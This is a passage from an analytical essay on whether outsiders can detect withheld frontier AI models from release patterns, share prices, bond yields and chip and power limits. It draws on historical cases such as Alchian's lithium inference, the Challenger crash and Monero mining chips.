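A lack of chips can also delay the release of a strong model, an explanation Altman gave in August 2025. Suppose a company can answer 100 million requests a day with its current model, and a better model needs four times as many chips for each answer. The company could answer only 25 million requests a day with the better model, so it might wait for new chips or train a smaller version first.

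Google's response to Mythos Preview could fit any of these explanations. In May 2026 it released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored about the same as the Gemini model it had released in February. It didn't come that close to the frontier again until Gemini 4 Argon, which it gave to partners on 30 September, 176 days after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI lists a Google system called AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased in May, so Google had some unreleased work during the wait, although the system may have been built around a model that customers could already use.

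Companies with a known stronger model fell behind a rival on a public index in three of these episodes: OpenAI in the spring of 2025, Anthropic in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI in November 2026. Only the first led the company to release the stronger model in its next major launch. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as before, gives a probability of 2/5 that such a company will release it and 3/5 that it will not. A company with no stronger model cannot release one. If the gaps in those three cases were large, a modest reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which would lower a 50% belief in a large gap to 38%. This is stronger evidence than similar scores provide, but it rests on three cases, and in the two most recent the company did not release its stronger model in the next major launch. If companies increasingly withhold models because they consider them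 dangerous, modest replies will become even weaker evidence.

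## Earlier cases of reading hidden technology from market data

Prices, sales, test scores and release dates are weak evidence about withheld AI models, but people have used market data to uncover other closely guarded secrets. In the best-known case, an economist used share prices to work out which metal the United States was putting into its hydrogen bombs. This section examines what made such inferences possible and how reliable they were.

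### How an event study works

Most of these cases rely on event studies, which test whether an asset's price moved more around an event than its usual relation to the market predicts. In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) sets out the steps for economics students. The researcher chooses an event, the shares to examine, an estimation period before the event and an event window around it.

The estimation period shows how the share normally behaves. A return is the percentage change in a price over a day or a week, and the researcher usually fits a straight line:

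normal return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. For each day in the event window, the researcher subtracts the normal return from the actual return to get the abnormal return. The sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.

The last step is to compare that sum with ordinary noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns in the estimation period, and the window lasts *n* days:

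*t* = cumulative abnormal return / (σ × √*n*)

The formula uses the square root of *n* because random rises and falls partly cancel out. A share with no news will give a *t* above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time.

Suppose a share has an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.2, and the window lasts three days:

| Day | Market return | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.25% | 4.0% | 2.75% |
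| 2 | −0.5% | −0.55% | 1.5% | 2.05% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.65% | 2.0% | 1.35% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 6.15%. If σ is 2%, the noise over three days is 3.46% and *t* is 1.78, so a share with no news would move this much about one time in thirteen. If σ is 1%, *t* is 3.55, and chance is very unlikely to explain the return.

A secret contract is also easier to detect in the share price of a small company. A contract worth $50 million adds 10% to the value of a $500 million company but only 0.1% to that of a $50 billion company, and nobody could pick out a rise of 0.1%. Searching through many shares also produces false positives. Among four unrelated shares with no news, there is a 19% chance that at least one passes the 5% test by chance, and among a hundred such shares about five will pass.

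### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, employed physicists and economists. Some of the physicists knew how the hydrogen bomb worked but weren't allowed to tell the economists. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs how one of the economists, Armen Alchian, tried to find out anyway.

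The first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen that has to stay extremely cold. A solid fuel would make it much easier to build a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Alchian's candidates for the essential metal were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up the producers in a government yearbook, which took about ten minutes, and got their share prices from a stockbroker. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen steeply, while the others had hardly moved. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and RAND soon told him to withdraw it.

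He was right about lithium, but his two accounts, both given decades later, differ from each other and from the prices that Newhard found in the *Wall Street Journal*.

| | Alchian's 1996 essay | Alchian's 2000 interview | Newspaper record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the rise | $2 or $3 in August | $2 | $3.50 at its lowest, in mid-September 1953 |
| Price after the rise | About $13 in December | About $10, around September or October | $5.125 at the end of December 1953 |
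| After the bomb test | The price stabilized | Not mentioned | $13.125 on 23 March 1954 and $28.75 by the end of the year |

If Alchian wrote the memo in January 1954, according to the essay's date, he had seen the share price rise 46% from its September low to the end of December, and perhaps reach about $7.60 by the end of January. The price didn't reach $13 until three weeks after the test. He may have combined prices from before and after the test when he recalled them more than forty years later.

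The accounts also differ on when Alchian did the work. Newhard dates the study to 1954 and connects it with Castle Bravo, the first American test of a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, on 1 March local time. Struby puts it in late 1953, months before that test. The memo is lost, so it can't be used to settle the date. Newhard writes that RAND confiscated and destroyed it, whereas Alchian said in the interview that he "took it and put it away".

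Newhard repeated the exercise with four companies, one for each metal. Lithium Corporation's share price rose by 73% in the two months before Castle Bravo and by a further 28% in March. That month the thorium producer rose by 20% and the thallium producer by 15%, the beryllium producer fell by 5%, and the Dow Jones index rose by about 3%. Over 1954, Lithium Corporation gained 461%, while the other three gained between 61% and 64%. Anyone comparing the four companies would have picked lithium, but with less confidence in March than in December.

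Struby formally checked whether the rise before the test was larger than normal noise, which this comparison doesn't show. The estimation period was January to July 1953, and the event window was August to December. Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return became statistically significant in mid-November and mostly remained significant until mid-December. But when Struby ended the estimation period in June instead of July, the weekly result was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

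Adding data from April to December 1954 to the estimation period weakened the result much more. With those months included, the abnormal returns were mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954, after the test. The share rose faster in the added months and moved more closely with the market, with a daily β of 1.42 instead of 0.42, so including them makes the earlier rise look less unusual. They may be a poor guide to normal behaviour, though, because investors could still have been reacting to the bomb.

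A more serious problem is that Lithium Corporation had other good news. On 30 November 1953 it reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier. The abnormal returns began before that report, so people who already knew about the earnings may have been buying the stock. Makers of grease and ceramics, who took about two thirds of the lithium in 1954, were also using more of it.

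Some of the secret was also in print. *Popular Science* speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new bomb that was "simpler, cheaper, and easier to transport than earlier models". Alchian said he used no inside information, and there is no reason to doubt him. But if he wrote the memo at the end of January, he could have learned about lithium from a newspaper.

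The civilian boom weakens the evidence from Lithium Corporation's share price, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the four metals are equally likely at first, and the right metal's producer has a 70% chance of having the best-performing share, while each of the others has a 10% chance. If Lithium Corporation's share performs best, the probability of lithium rises from 25% to 70%. But if booming civilian sales gave the company a 30% chance of leading even when the bomb used another metal, the probability rises only to 44%.

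Newhard could have tested the civilian explanation further by comparing lithium producers with different customers. The study used only Lithium Corporation, as Alchian had, and left out two other producers, Foote Mineral and American Potash. If military demand was driving share prices, a company better placed to supply the government should have gained more than one that sold mainly to grease makers.

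The case for a real military signal rests on how much lithium the bomb programme needed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, agreed to begin producing lithium for possible bomb use in June 1951, nearly three years before Castle Bravo. Lithium Corporation's sales doubled from 1954 to 1955 and almost doubled again the next year. By the early 1960s, the commission was receiving more than half of all lithium production. Purchases on that scale are harder to hide from suppliers than a bomb's design is.

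### The Challenger crash

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Nobody had announced a cause, but by the end of the day one contractor's share price had fallen far more than the others'. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, studied the four main companies involved:

| Company | Role | Return on the day | Standard deviations from its average |
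|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.9% | 6.5 |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.3% | 1.9 |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.5% | 1.4 |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.1% | 1.6 |

In June a presidential commission concluded that seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets had failed in the cold. The company had lost about $200 million in market value on the day of the disaster. Maloney and Mulherin estimated that the disaster eventually cost it about the same amount in settlements, unpaid repairs and lost contracts.

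Morton Thiokol also depended more on NASA, which provided 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% at the other companies. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that investors expecting fewer shuttle flights would explain a fall of only about 4.5% in its share price.

At first, the biggest fall in share price pointed to the wrong company. When Morton Thiokol's shares resumed trading at 12:36 p.m., they were 6% below their price before the shuttle crash, while shares in Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, were 8% below. The trading halt was a better clue. The New York Stock Exchange had stopped trading in Morton Thiokol at 11:52 a.m. because so many people wanted to sell.

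Maloney and Mulherin couldn't establish who had brought the information to the market. They found no reported trades by Morton Thiokol's insiders that day, although engineers and junior managers didn't have to report theirs. Some of the company's engineers had recommended postponing the launch that morning. Anyone who knew the cause had little chance to profit from it. Even if informed sellers had sold every share traded before the halt, together they would have avoided losses of only about $114,000.

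Morton Thiokol's share price revealed that the company was at fault only after a public disaster had made the cause an urgent question, which is discouraging for anyone looking for hidden technology. NASA and Thiokol had known about problems with the seals for at least a year. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading or price movements in Thiokol's shares on earlier launch days, and no unusual bets against them. Investors either didn't know about the defect or didn't think it would matter.

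### Secretly authorised coups

During the Cold War, the US government planned to overthrow several governments that had seized companies' property. The companies would probably get their property back after a successful coup, so their share prices should rise if traders learned that officials had approved a coup. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) tested this with declassified plans for Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile.

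They identified 22 secret decisions, mostly approvals but some cancellations. They measured each company's exposure as the value of its seized property divided by the company's earlier market value. For a company with 100% exposure, they estimated an average abnormal return of 9.4% in the four days starting with an approval, and 13.4% after sixteen days. The shares gained about three times as much from the secret approvals as from the coups themselves.

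Several checks make luck an unlikely explanation. When Dube and colleagues moved all the dates forwards or backwards by between 5 and 40 days, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect for similar companies in the same industries. Of the 22 decisions, 13 produced returns in the top fifth of the normal range, compared with the four or five expected by chance.

The effect was large in the Congo, Guatemala and Iran, statistically insignificant in Chile, and absent in Cuba. The plans against Cuba were so widely reported that another secret approval may not have been news to traders. They may also have doubted that the invasion would succeed.

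An outsider at the time would have had a much harder task than the researchers, who knew from the documents which days to examine. United Fruit had lost property in Guatemala worth about 15% of its market value, so the estimated effect of an approval on its share price was 2.4% over four days. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of 1.16%, or 2.3% over four days. At that volatility, a rise of 2.4% or more would happen by chance in about 15% of four-day periods, or nine or ten times a year, so no one could have inferred from one such rise that a coup had been approved.

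Dube and colleagues could detect the leaks because they combined 22 dated decisions across several companies, but they couldn't identify the traders. Officials did have close ties to the companies. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA when most of these operations began, had sat on United Fruit's board.

### Arms makers and embargoes

*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2010) looked for secret weapons sales to countries under United Nations arms embargoes. If fighting suddenly gets worse, the embargo will probably last longer, so the share price of an arms company that obeys it should fall. The share price of a company that breaks it should rise, because demand for its weapons increases.

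They examined 153 arms makers and 18 sudden changes in eight conflicts between 1990 and 2005. For companies based in countries with little corruption, an event that increased the fighting lowered the share price by an average of 0.4% over three days. For companies in more corrupt countries, it raised the price by an average of 0.7%. They found no such difference for events outside embargoes, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because the two groups made different kinds of weapons.

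This is reasonable evidence that some companies in the more corrupt countries broke embargoes, provided that investors knew about the sales, but it is much weaker evidence against any particular company. DellaVigna and La Ferrara also tested each company's share price reaction to each event. Of roughly 1,800 pairs of companies and events, about 150 showed a reaction consistent with illegal sales. If the test flagged 5% of innocent pairs as consistent with illegal sales, chance alone would produce about 90 such reactions.

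They therefore looked for companies whose stock prices reacted suspiciously more than once in the same conflict. They found 19, but considered the evidence too uncertain to name any of them. UN investigators' reports couldn't confirm the suspicions because they named brokers and intermediaries, but none of the listed companies in the sample. The stock price reactions were more suspicious in conflicts that UN experts had written more reports about, but this supports the suspicions only indirectly.

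### Secret mining chips on the Monero network

Public numbers other than share prices can also reveal secrets. Monero is a cryptocurrency whose "miners" run computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new coins. Monero's developers chose a puzzle that suited ordinary processors and graphics cards, hoping nobody would find it worthwhile to build specialised chips.

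The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a miner solves one about every two minutes. Anyone can therefore estimate the total computing power on the network:

attempts per second = average attempts needed per puzzle / 120

If a puzzle takes 120 billion attempts on average and the network solves one about every two minutes, it is making about a billion attempts per second. The rate had risen steeply to roughly that level by early 2018, and some users suspected that somebody was mining with undisclosed chips. But the price of Monero had also soared in 2017, which gave owners of ordinary computers a good reason to start mining.

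In March 2018 the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain announced a specialised machine for Monero's puzzle. On 6 April, Monero's developers changed the puzzle slightly. Ordinary computers needed only a software update, but chips built for the old puzzle could not solve the new one. The network's computing power fell by roughly half or more.

That fall was much better evidence than the earlier rise, because the change affected specialised chips and ordinary computers differently. But it didn't show exactly how much of the network's computing power came from secret chips. Suppose the network went from 1,000 million attempts per second to 450 million. Some ordinary computers may also have dropped out, because their owners didn't update their software or moved to copies of Monero that kept the old puzzle. If 10% of ordinary computing power dropped out, ordinary computers had provided 500 million attempts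 per second before the change and secret chips the other 500 million. If 30% dropped out, the chips had provided only about 360 million.

That May, David Vorick, a developer whose company designed mining chips, wrote that secret chips had supplied more than half of Monero's computing power for almost a year before anyone noticed. If he is right, outsiders missed the chips even though they could see the network's total computing power throughout that time. The total measured the chips' work directly, but it didn't show what kind of machine was doing the work until the developers changed the puzzle.

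### Public-key cryptography

A major invention sometimes seems to leave no trace in markets. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encode a message and keeps the decoding key private. Much of the security of online shopping and banking now depends on it.

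James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ had worked out by 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working independently in the United States, published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT devised essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997.

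No one appears to have inferred the British discovery from market data in those 27 years. The discovery was mathematical, so GCHQ didn't need to buy an unusual material to develop it. GCHQ also seems to have made little practical use of it at the time, partly because computers were too slow, and there was no obvious company whose shares would rise because of it. A trace may exist that nobody has looked for, but an outsider in 1974 wouldn't have known where to start.

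A better method of training AI models could be similar. Training a very large model takes many chips, but a researcher can discover how to get more out of the same chips without buying anything.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Possible answers | Link between the secret and public data | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Four metals | A small company specialised in lithium | Declassified records |
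| Challenger | Four main contractors | The company at fault would lose money | A presidential commission |
| Coups | A coup approved or not | Companies would recover their property | Declassified plans |
| Embargo breaking | 153 arms makers | Fighting would increase illegal sales | None for any single company |
| Monero | Specialised chips or ordinary computers | Anyone could calculate the total computing power | The change of puzzle |
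| Public-key cryptography | No list | None known | GCHQ's own disclosure |

In the clearest successes, people started with a short list. Alchian had to choose among four metals, and traders in 1986 among four contractors. The study of embargoes covered 153 suspects, and its evidence wasn't strong enough to safely accuse any of them. Outsiders looking for a withheld AI model also have a short list of leading companies, but their question is harder because they must find out whether there is a large gap at all, and how large it is. Alchian already knew that the bomb contained some essential metal, and the traders knew that something on the shuttle had failed.

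The secret also had to noticeably affect something outsiders could measure. Lithium Corporation was small and specialised enough for bomb orders to change its value noticeably. Newhard left out DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto, which also handled nuclear materials, because they were too large and diversified for the bomb to affect their share prices much. The Monero chips affected a public number directly, so outsiders could detect them without anyone trading on the secret.

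Share prices can reveal a secret only if people who know something about it can trade. Lithium suppliers, rocket engineers and friends of CIA officials could all have bought or sold the relevant shares, but researchers haven't identified the traders in any of these cases. Newhard notes that major American legislation against insider trading came only in the 1980s, so employees who know a company's secrets have more reason not to trade on them today than they did in 1954.

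Finally, someone later learned the truth independently of the market data. Without the declassified records, Alchian's memo would be only a guess based on a rising share price. Confirmation also allows researchers to count the failures, as Dube and colleagues did for Cuba and Chile.

People rarely count failures when they retell famous cases. Suppose twenty analysts each use share prices to guess a different secret, each secret has four possible answers, and the prices contain no information. About five analysts will be right by luck and have a success to report, while the other fifteen will probably never mention their guesses. If beryllium shares had risen fastest in 1953, Alchian might have written a mistaken memo that RAND had no reason to suppress, and hardly anyone would have heard of it.

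## What stock and chip markets add

Alchian could look for the bomb's secret in the share price of a small lithium company because bomb orders would raise the company's value. A strong AI model might lower the value of companies whose products it could replace. Since November 2026, investors have also been able to trade shares in Anthropic. Bond yields and the supply of chips are less direct sources of evidence.

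### Cybersecurity shares and the Mythos leak

In late March 2026, an unsecured data store exposed details of Claude Mythos, and Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing the model, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026). Anthropic's staff had by then been using an early version for about a month. Cybersecurity shares fell on Friday 27 March because investors feared that AI companies would take business from security firms. Digital Today reported premarket falls, Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026) reported the steepest falls in early trading, and Hargreaves Lansdown gave prices at 15:15 GMT (11:15 a.m. in New York).

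| Company | Before the market opened | Early trading | 11:15 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −6.0% | More than −7.8% | −5.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −4.6% | More than −8.2% | −5.5% |
| Zscaler | −4.7% | More than −9.5% | −5.6% |
| Tenable | Not reported | More than −13% | −8.3% |

These are simple price changes, not results from a formal study, and some of the fall was due to the wider market. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell about 1% that day (ThreatCluster, *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*). The iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds many cybersecurity shares, fell 4.5% (Nath, 2026, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*).

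A rough event study suggests that the fund's fall was more than noise. I assume that the fund normally moves 1.1 times as much as the market and that its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2%. On those assumptions, the fund should have fallen by 1.1%, which leaves an abnormal return of −3.4% and a *t* of −2.8. A move that large in either direction would happen by chance about once in 200 days.

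Prices moved after the news, which suggests most traders didn't already know about Mythos or didn't think it mattered. Otherwise they would have sold earlier, and the leak would have had little effect.

A few people could still have traded on the secret without anyone noticing. There were 23 trading days from 24 February, when staff got the model, to 26 March. Over that period, ordinary noise in the fund's price adds up to 1.2% × √23, or 5.8%. If informed selling had slowly pushed the price down by the full 3.4% before the leak, *t* would have been only −0.6. Nobody appears to have published a formal test of those weeks, and even a careful one would probably have missed such selling.

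A fall in share prices could also be a false warning of an unreleased model. Shares in CrowdStrike, Zscaler and SentinelOne fell on 23 February, a day before Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. But Quinn, in *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, attributed the fall to Claude Code Security, a tool Anthropic had just publicly announced that scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs. The timing was probably a coincidence.

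Analysts disagreed about which way a strong model should push these shares. The bank Berenberg, quoted by Hargreaves Lansdown, said that the abilities were "not new in principle" and mostly concerned helping developers write safer code. Analysts at Stephens, another investment bank, thought that a model like Mythos might increase the threat from hackers and so wouldn't reduce the need for security products. A trader who knew about Mythos in early March and agreed with Stephens might have bought these shares, while a trader with the opposite view would have sold them, and their trades could have cancelled out.

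The official announcement on 7 April is a poorer test because investors had already known about the model for eleven days. It also named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners who would get access, so any change in their share prices could have reflected the partnership as much as the model.

### Anthropic's first four days of trading

Anthropic's own shares should be a more direct measure of its unreleased models, but they began trading on Nasdaq only on 19 November 2026, so there are four trading days of data in the autumn window and none in the earlier ones. OpenAI has no listed shares.

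Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO). They opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at about $97, up 17%, while the Dow Jones index fell 1,100 points, according to *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%* (Dittman, 2026).

The next day, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported the news at 1:46 p.m. New York time, hours after Anthropic's shares had fallen. They were down more than 9% before the market opened (Tangermann, 2026, *It’s Looking Like Anthropic Stock Is About to Get Hammered*). Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the price at $87.28 at 12:21 p.m. The shares closed at $88.91, down 8.5% for the day (Driebusch, Clark and colleagues, 2026, *The Blame Game Has Begun Over Anthropic’s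 Turbulent Trading Debut*). The price therefore rose 1.9% between the Reuters report and the close, but some of that rise may have come before the news of the proof.

The whole market fell that day, with the S&P 500 down 3.7% and the Nasdaq Composite down 5.3% (Rennison, 2026, *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 13.8% during a leadership crisis, according to Reuters (2026, *Wall Street ends sharply lower on AI selloff*).

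To separate the effect of the proof from the market's fall, we would need Anthropic's β, its usual sensitivity to the market, which nobody can estimate from one earlier day of trading. Anthropic's abnormal return was −3.2% if its β against the Nasdaq index is 1, but +2.1% if its β is 2. So we can't tell whether the proof raised or lowered the share price.

Anthropic's shares fell 1.5% on Monday, the first full trading day after the announcement that its unreleased model had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. They closed at about $87.60, as implied by Tuesday's close of $81.91, which was down 6.5% (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). The shares fell on Monday although other AI shares rose after Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

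This may be because investors had known since August that Anthropic had an unreleased research version of Claude, or because few customers pay for proofs. Some investors may also have been waiting for mathematicians to work through this one. A company can evidently have a very capable withheld model without having a high share price.

The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026) reports that the work on the proof took six weeks, so it began around 9 October, well before Anthropic priced its shares. If investors had heard about the work, the price of the company's shares in private sales might have risen. Nasdaq Private Market's *Anthropic Stock* estimated that price at $88.55 on 3 November, within 36 cents of the closing price on the day of the proof, but too much else happened between those dates for the similarity to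 be meaningful.

On Tuesday 24 November, Mills published the Axios report on unreleased models at 5:45 a.m. New York time. At 6:17 a.m., CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) carried a Reuters story that Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 IPO price. Premarket trading starts at 4 a.m., so the fall could have begun before the Axios report came out. Only minute-by-minute prices could show whether it did.

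The shares fell as low as $75.61 later that day, and the cause was "not immediately clear", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Choe (2026) reported in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that AI shares in general fell while much of the rest of the market rose. The analysts Dina quoted blamed an overpriced offering and the risk of slower data-center construction.

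The Axios report could also have moved the shares in either direction. A model "far more powerful" than anything on sale is good news for its owner, but a model that is too dangerous to sell brings in no revenue from customers. Even if we knew the report caused the fall, we would have learned only that investors cared more about the missing revenue than about the model's power.

Anthropic's size is another obstacle. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion that morning, by Dina's figures. If its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4%, which seems plausible after a week like this, a one-day effect would have to reach 8% to stand out. A withheld model would therefore have to add about $120 billion to the company's value on the day investors found out about it.

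Some trading doesn't reflect what investors know. Index funds, which buy whatever shares are in an index, could buy as much as 30% of the shares on offer, according to an estimate Dina cites. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. They presumably knew about the withheld models, but founders often sell some shares at a listing to spread their risk.

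A rough calculation suggests that quiet share prices are only weak evidence against a large gap. Suppose informed trading visibly moves some share price 10% of the time when there is a large gap, and an unexplained move of the same size happens by chance 5% of the time whether or not there is one. The probability of seeing nothing unusual is then 0.855 (0.9 × 0.95) with a large gap and 0.95 without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, which would lower a 50% belief in a large gap to 47%. An unexplained move would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2.9 (0.145/0.05), and would raise the belief to 74%. But anyone who watches twenty shares for a month will see plenty of unexplained moves.

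### What interest rates might reveal

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high if people expected AI to transform the economy soon.

If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer more to persuade them. If people think AI may kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. A standard formula combines the two:

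*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the consumption growth they expect, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, expected growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people come to expect 10% growth, or if they still expect 2% growth but see an 8% chance of extinction each year. A high rate therefore wouldn't reveal whether investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction, but a low rate would suggest that they did neither.

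Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with growth forecasts across countries and found that long-term rates were higher where people expected faster growth. When they first made the argument in early 2023, they concluded from low rates that markets didn't expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

There are good objections to this. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If the gains go mostly to a few owners, most savers won't expect to be richer. And an investor who is sure that markets are wrong can't easily profit, because a bet on higher long-term rates may lose money for years before it pays off, and the profit would be useless if everyone dies.

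Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Unlike the share-price changes above, it is a formal event study. It found that, on average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, although a simple reading of the theory suggests that an impressive release should raise them. The fall occurred in ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

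In their model, falling yields mean investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or great abundance, had become less likely. Investors may have expected more from these releases than they got. If so, they had overestimated what the companies were holding back, the opposite of failing to notice a secret model.

I wouldn't put much weight on that interpretation. The sample covers only two years of releases, and over weeks bond yields also respond to inflation figures, government borrowing and central banks. Fear of losing work could lower yields too. The releases were public, so the study can't show that bond investors knew about a model before its maker announced it.

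A single withheld model would be hard to find this way. Suppose transformative AI will raise growth from 2% to 10% within the next thirty years, and everyone learns it will come six months earlier than they thought. Average growth over thirty years rises by 8 × 0.5/30, or 0.13 percentage points, and with γ at 1 the thirty-year real rate rises by the same amount. Long-term yields often move by 0.05 points or more in a day, so investors might notice a sudden rise of 0.13 points. But if they thought the news had only a 10% chance of being true, the rise would be 0.013 points, too small to tell from noise.

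In the autumn of 2026, other news would have hidden even a larger effect. On 19 November, market prices implied a 94% chance that US interest rates would rise in December, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026). Driebusch and colleagues also listed rising borrowing costs for cloud-computing companies among investors' worries that month. Observers could have attributed a rise in yields to these pressures rather than to a withheld model.

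### How chips and power limit a secret training run

The supply of chips works differently from share prices and bond yields, because it doesn't depend on anyone trading on a secret. A company can't train a model on chips it doesn't have, so an outsider who knows how many it could be using can calculate the largest possible training run:

total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

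An operation is one addition or multiplication, and utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves.

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from the electricity they use. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the power lines and cooling equipment such a site needs are hard to hide from satellites.

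Suppose each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. The site can then run about 473,000 chips. Suppose also that each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell generation in a number format common in training, that utilisation is 40%, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

473,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations

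Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a three-month training run at this site could be more than 180 times as large.

The limit isn't exact. Some companies train in a less precise number format that can double the speed, and a run can use several sites at once or last longer. But Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that a run of more than about 15 months makes little sense, because a company that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. The limit also rises quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months.

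Even so, this limit can rule out some claims about secret models. If the best public model took 10²⁷ operations to train, no company could secretly have trained one with a hundred times as many at a site like Colossus 2, where 90 days of training would allow at most 3.7 times as many. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year after 2020, and at that rate a factor of 3.7 is about ten months of growth. The company would have to use the whole site for one run to reach it. Outsiders usually can't see how a company divides its chips, so they have to allow for this possibility, but the true maximum is probably lower.

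But a limit on the size of a training run doesn't limit how capable the resulting model is. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A common way to account for this is:

effective compute = total operations × algorithmic efficiency

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. A company 8 months ahead of its rivals in methods could therefore get twice as much from the same chips. If it found a method ten times as efficient, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations would match one of 3.7 × 10²⁸ by the old method, and the site would use no more electricity than before.

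A company can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. It might use a thousand times as much computing on a famous conjecture as on a customer's question and still need only a small part of its chips. In the autumn of 2026, an outsider with perfect records of every chip and power line could have ruled out an enormous secret training run, but wouldn't have learned from them that a version of Claude was about to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

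Chip limits are more useful for judging smaller companies. With 10,000 of the same chips, a company could do about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To match a model that took 10²⁷ operations, it would need methods about 13 times as efficient, which is more than two years of progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate. If such a company claims to have a secret model better than anything on sale, the claim is probably false, unless the company started from someone else's model.
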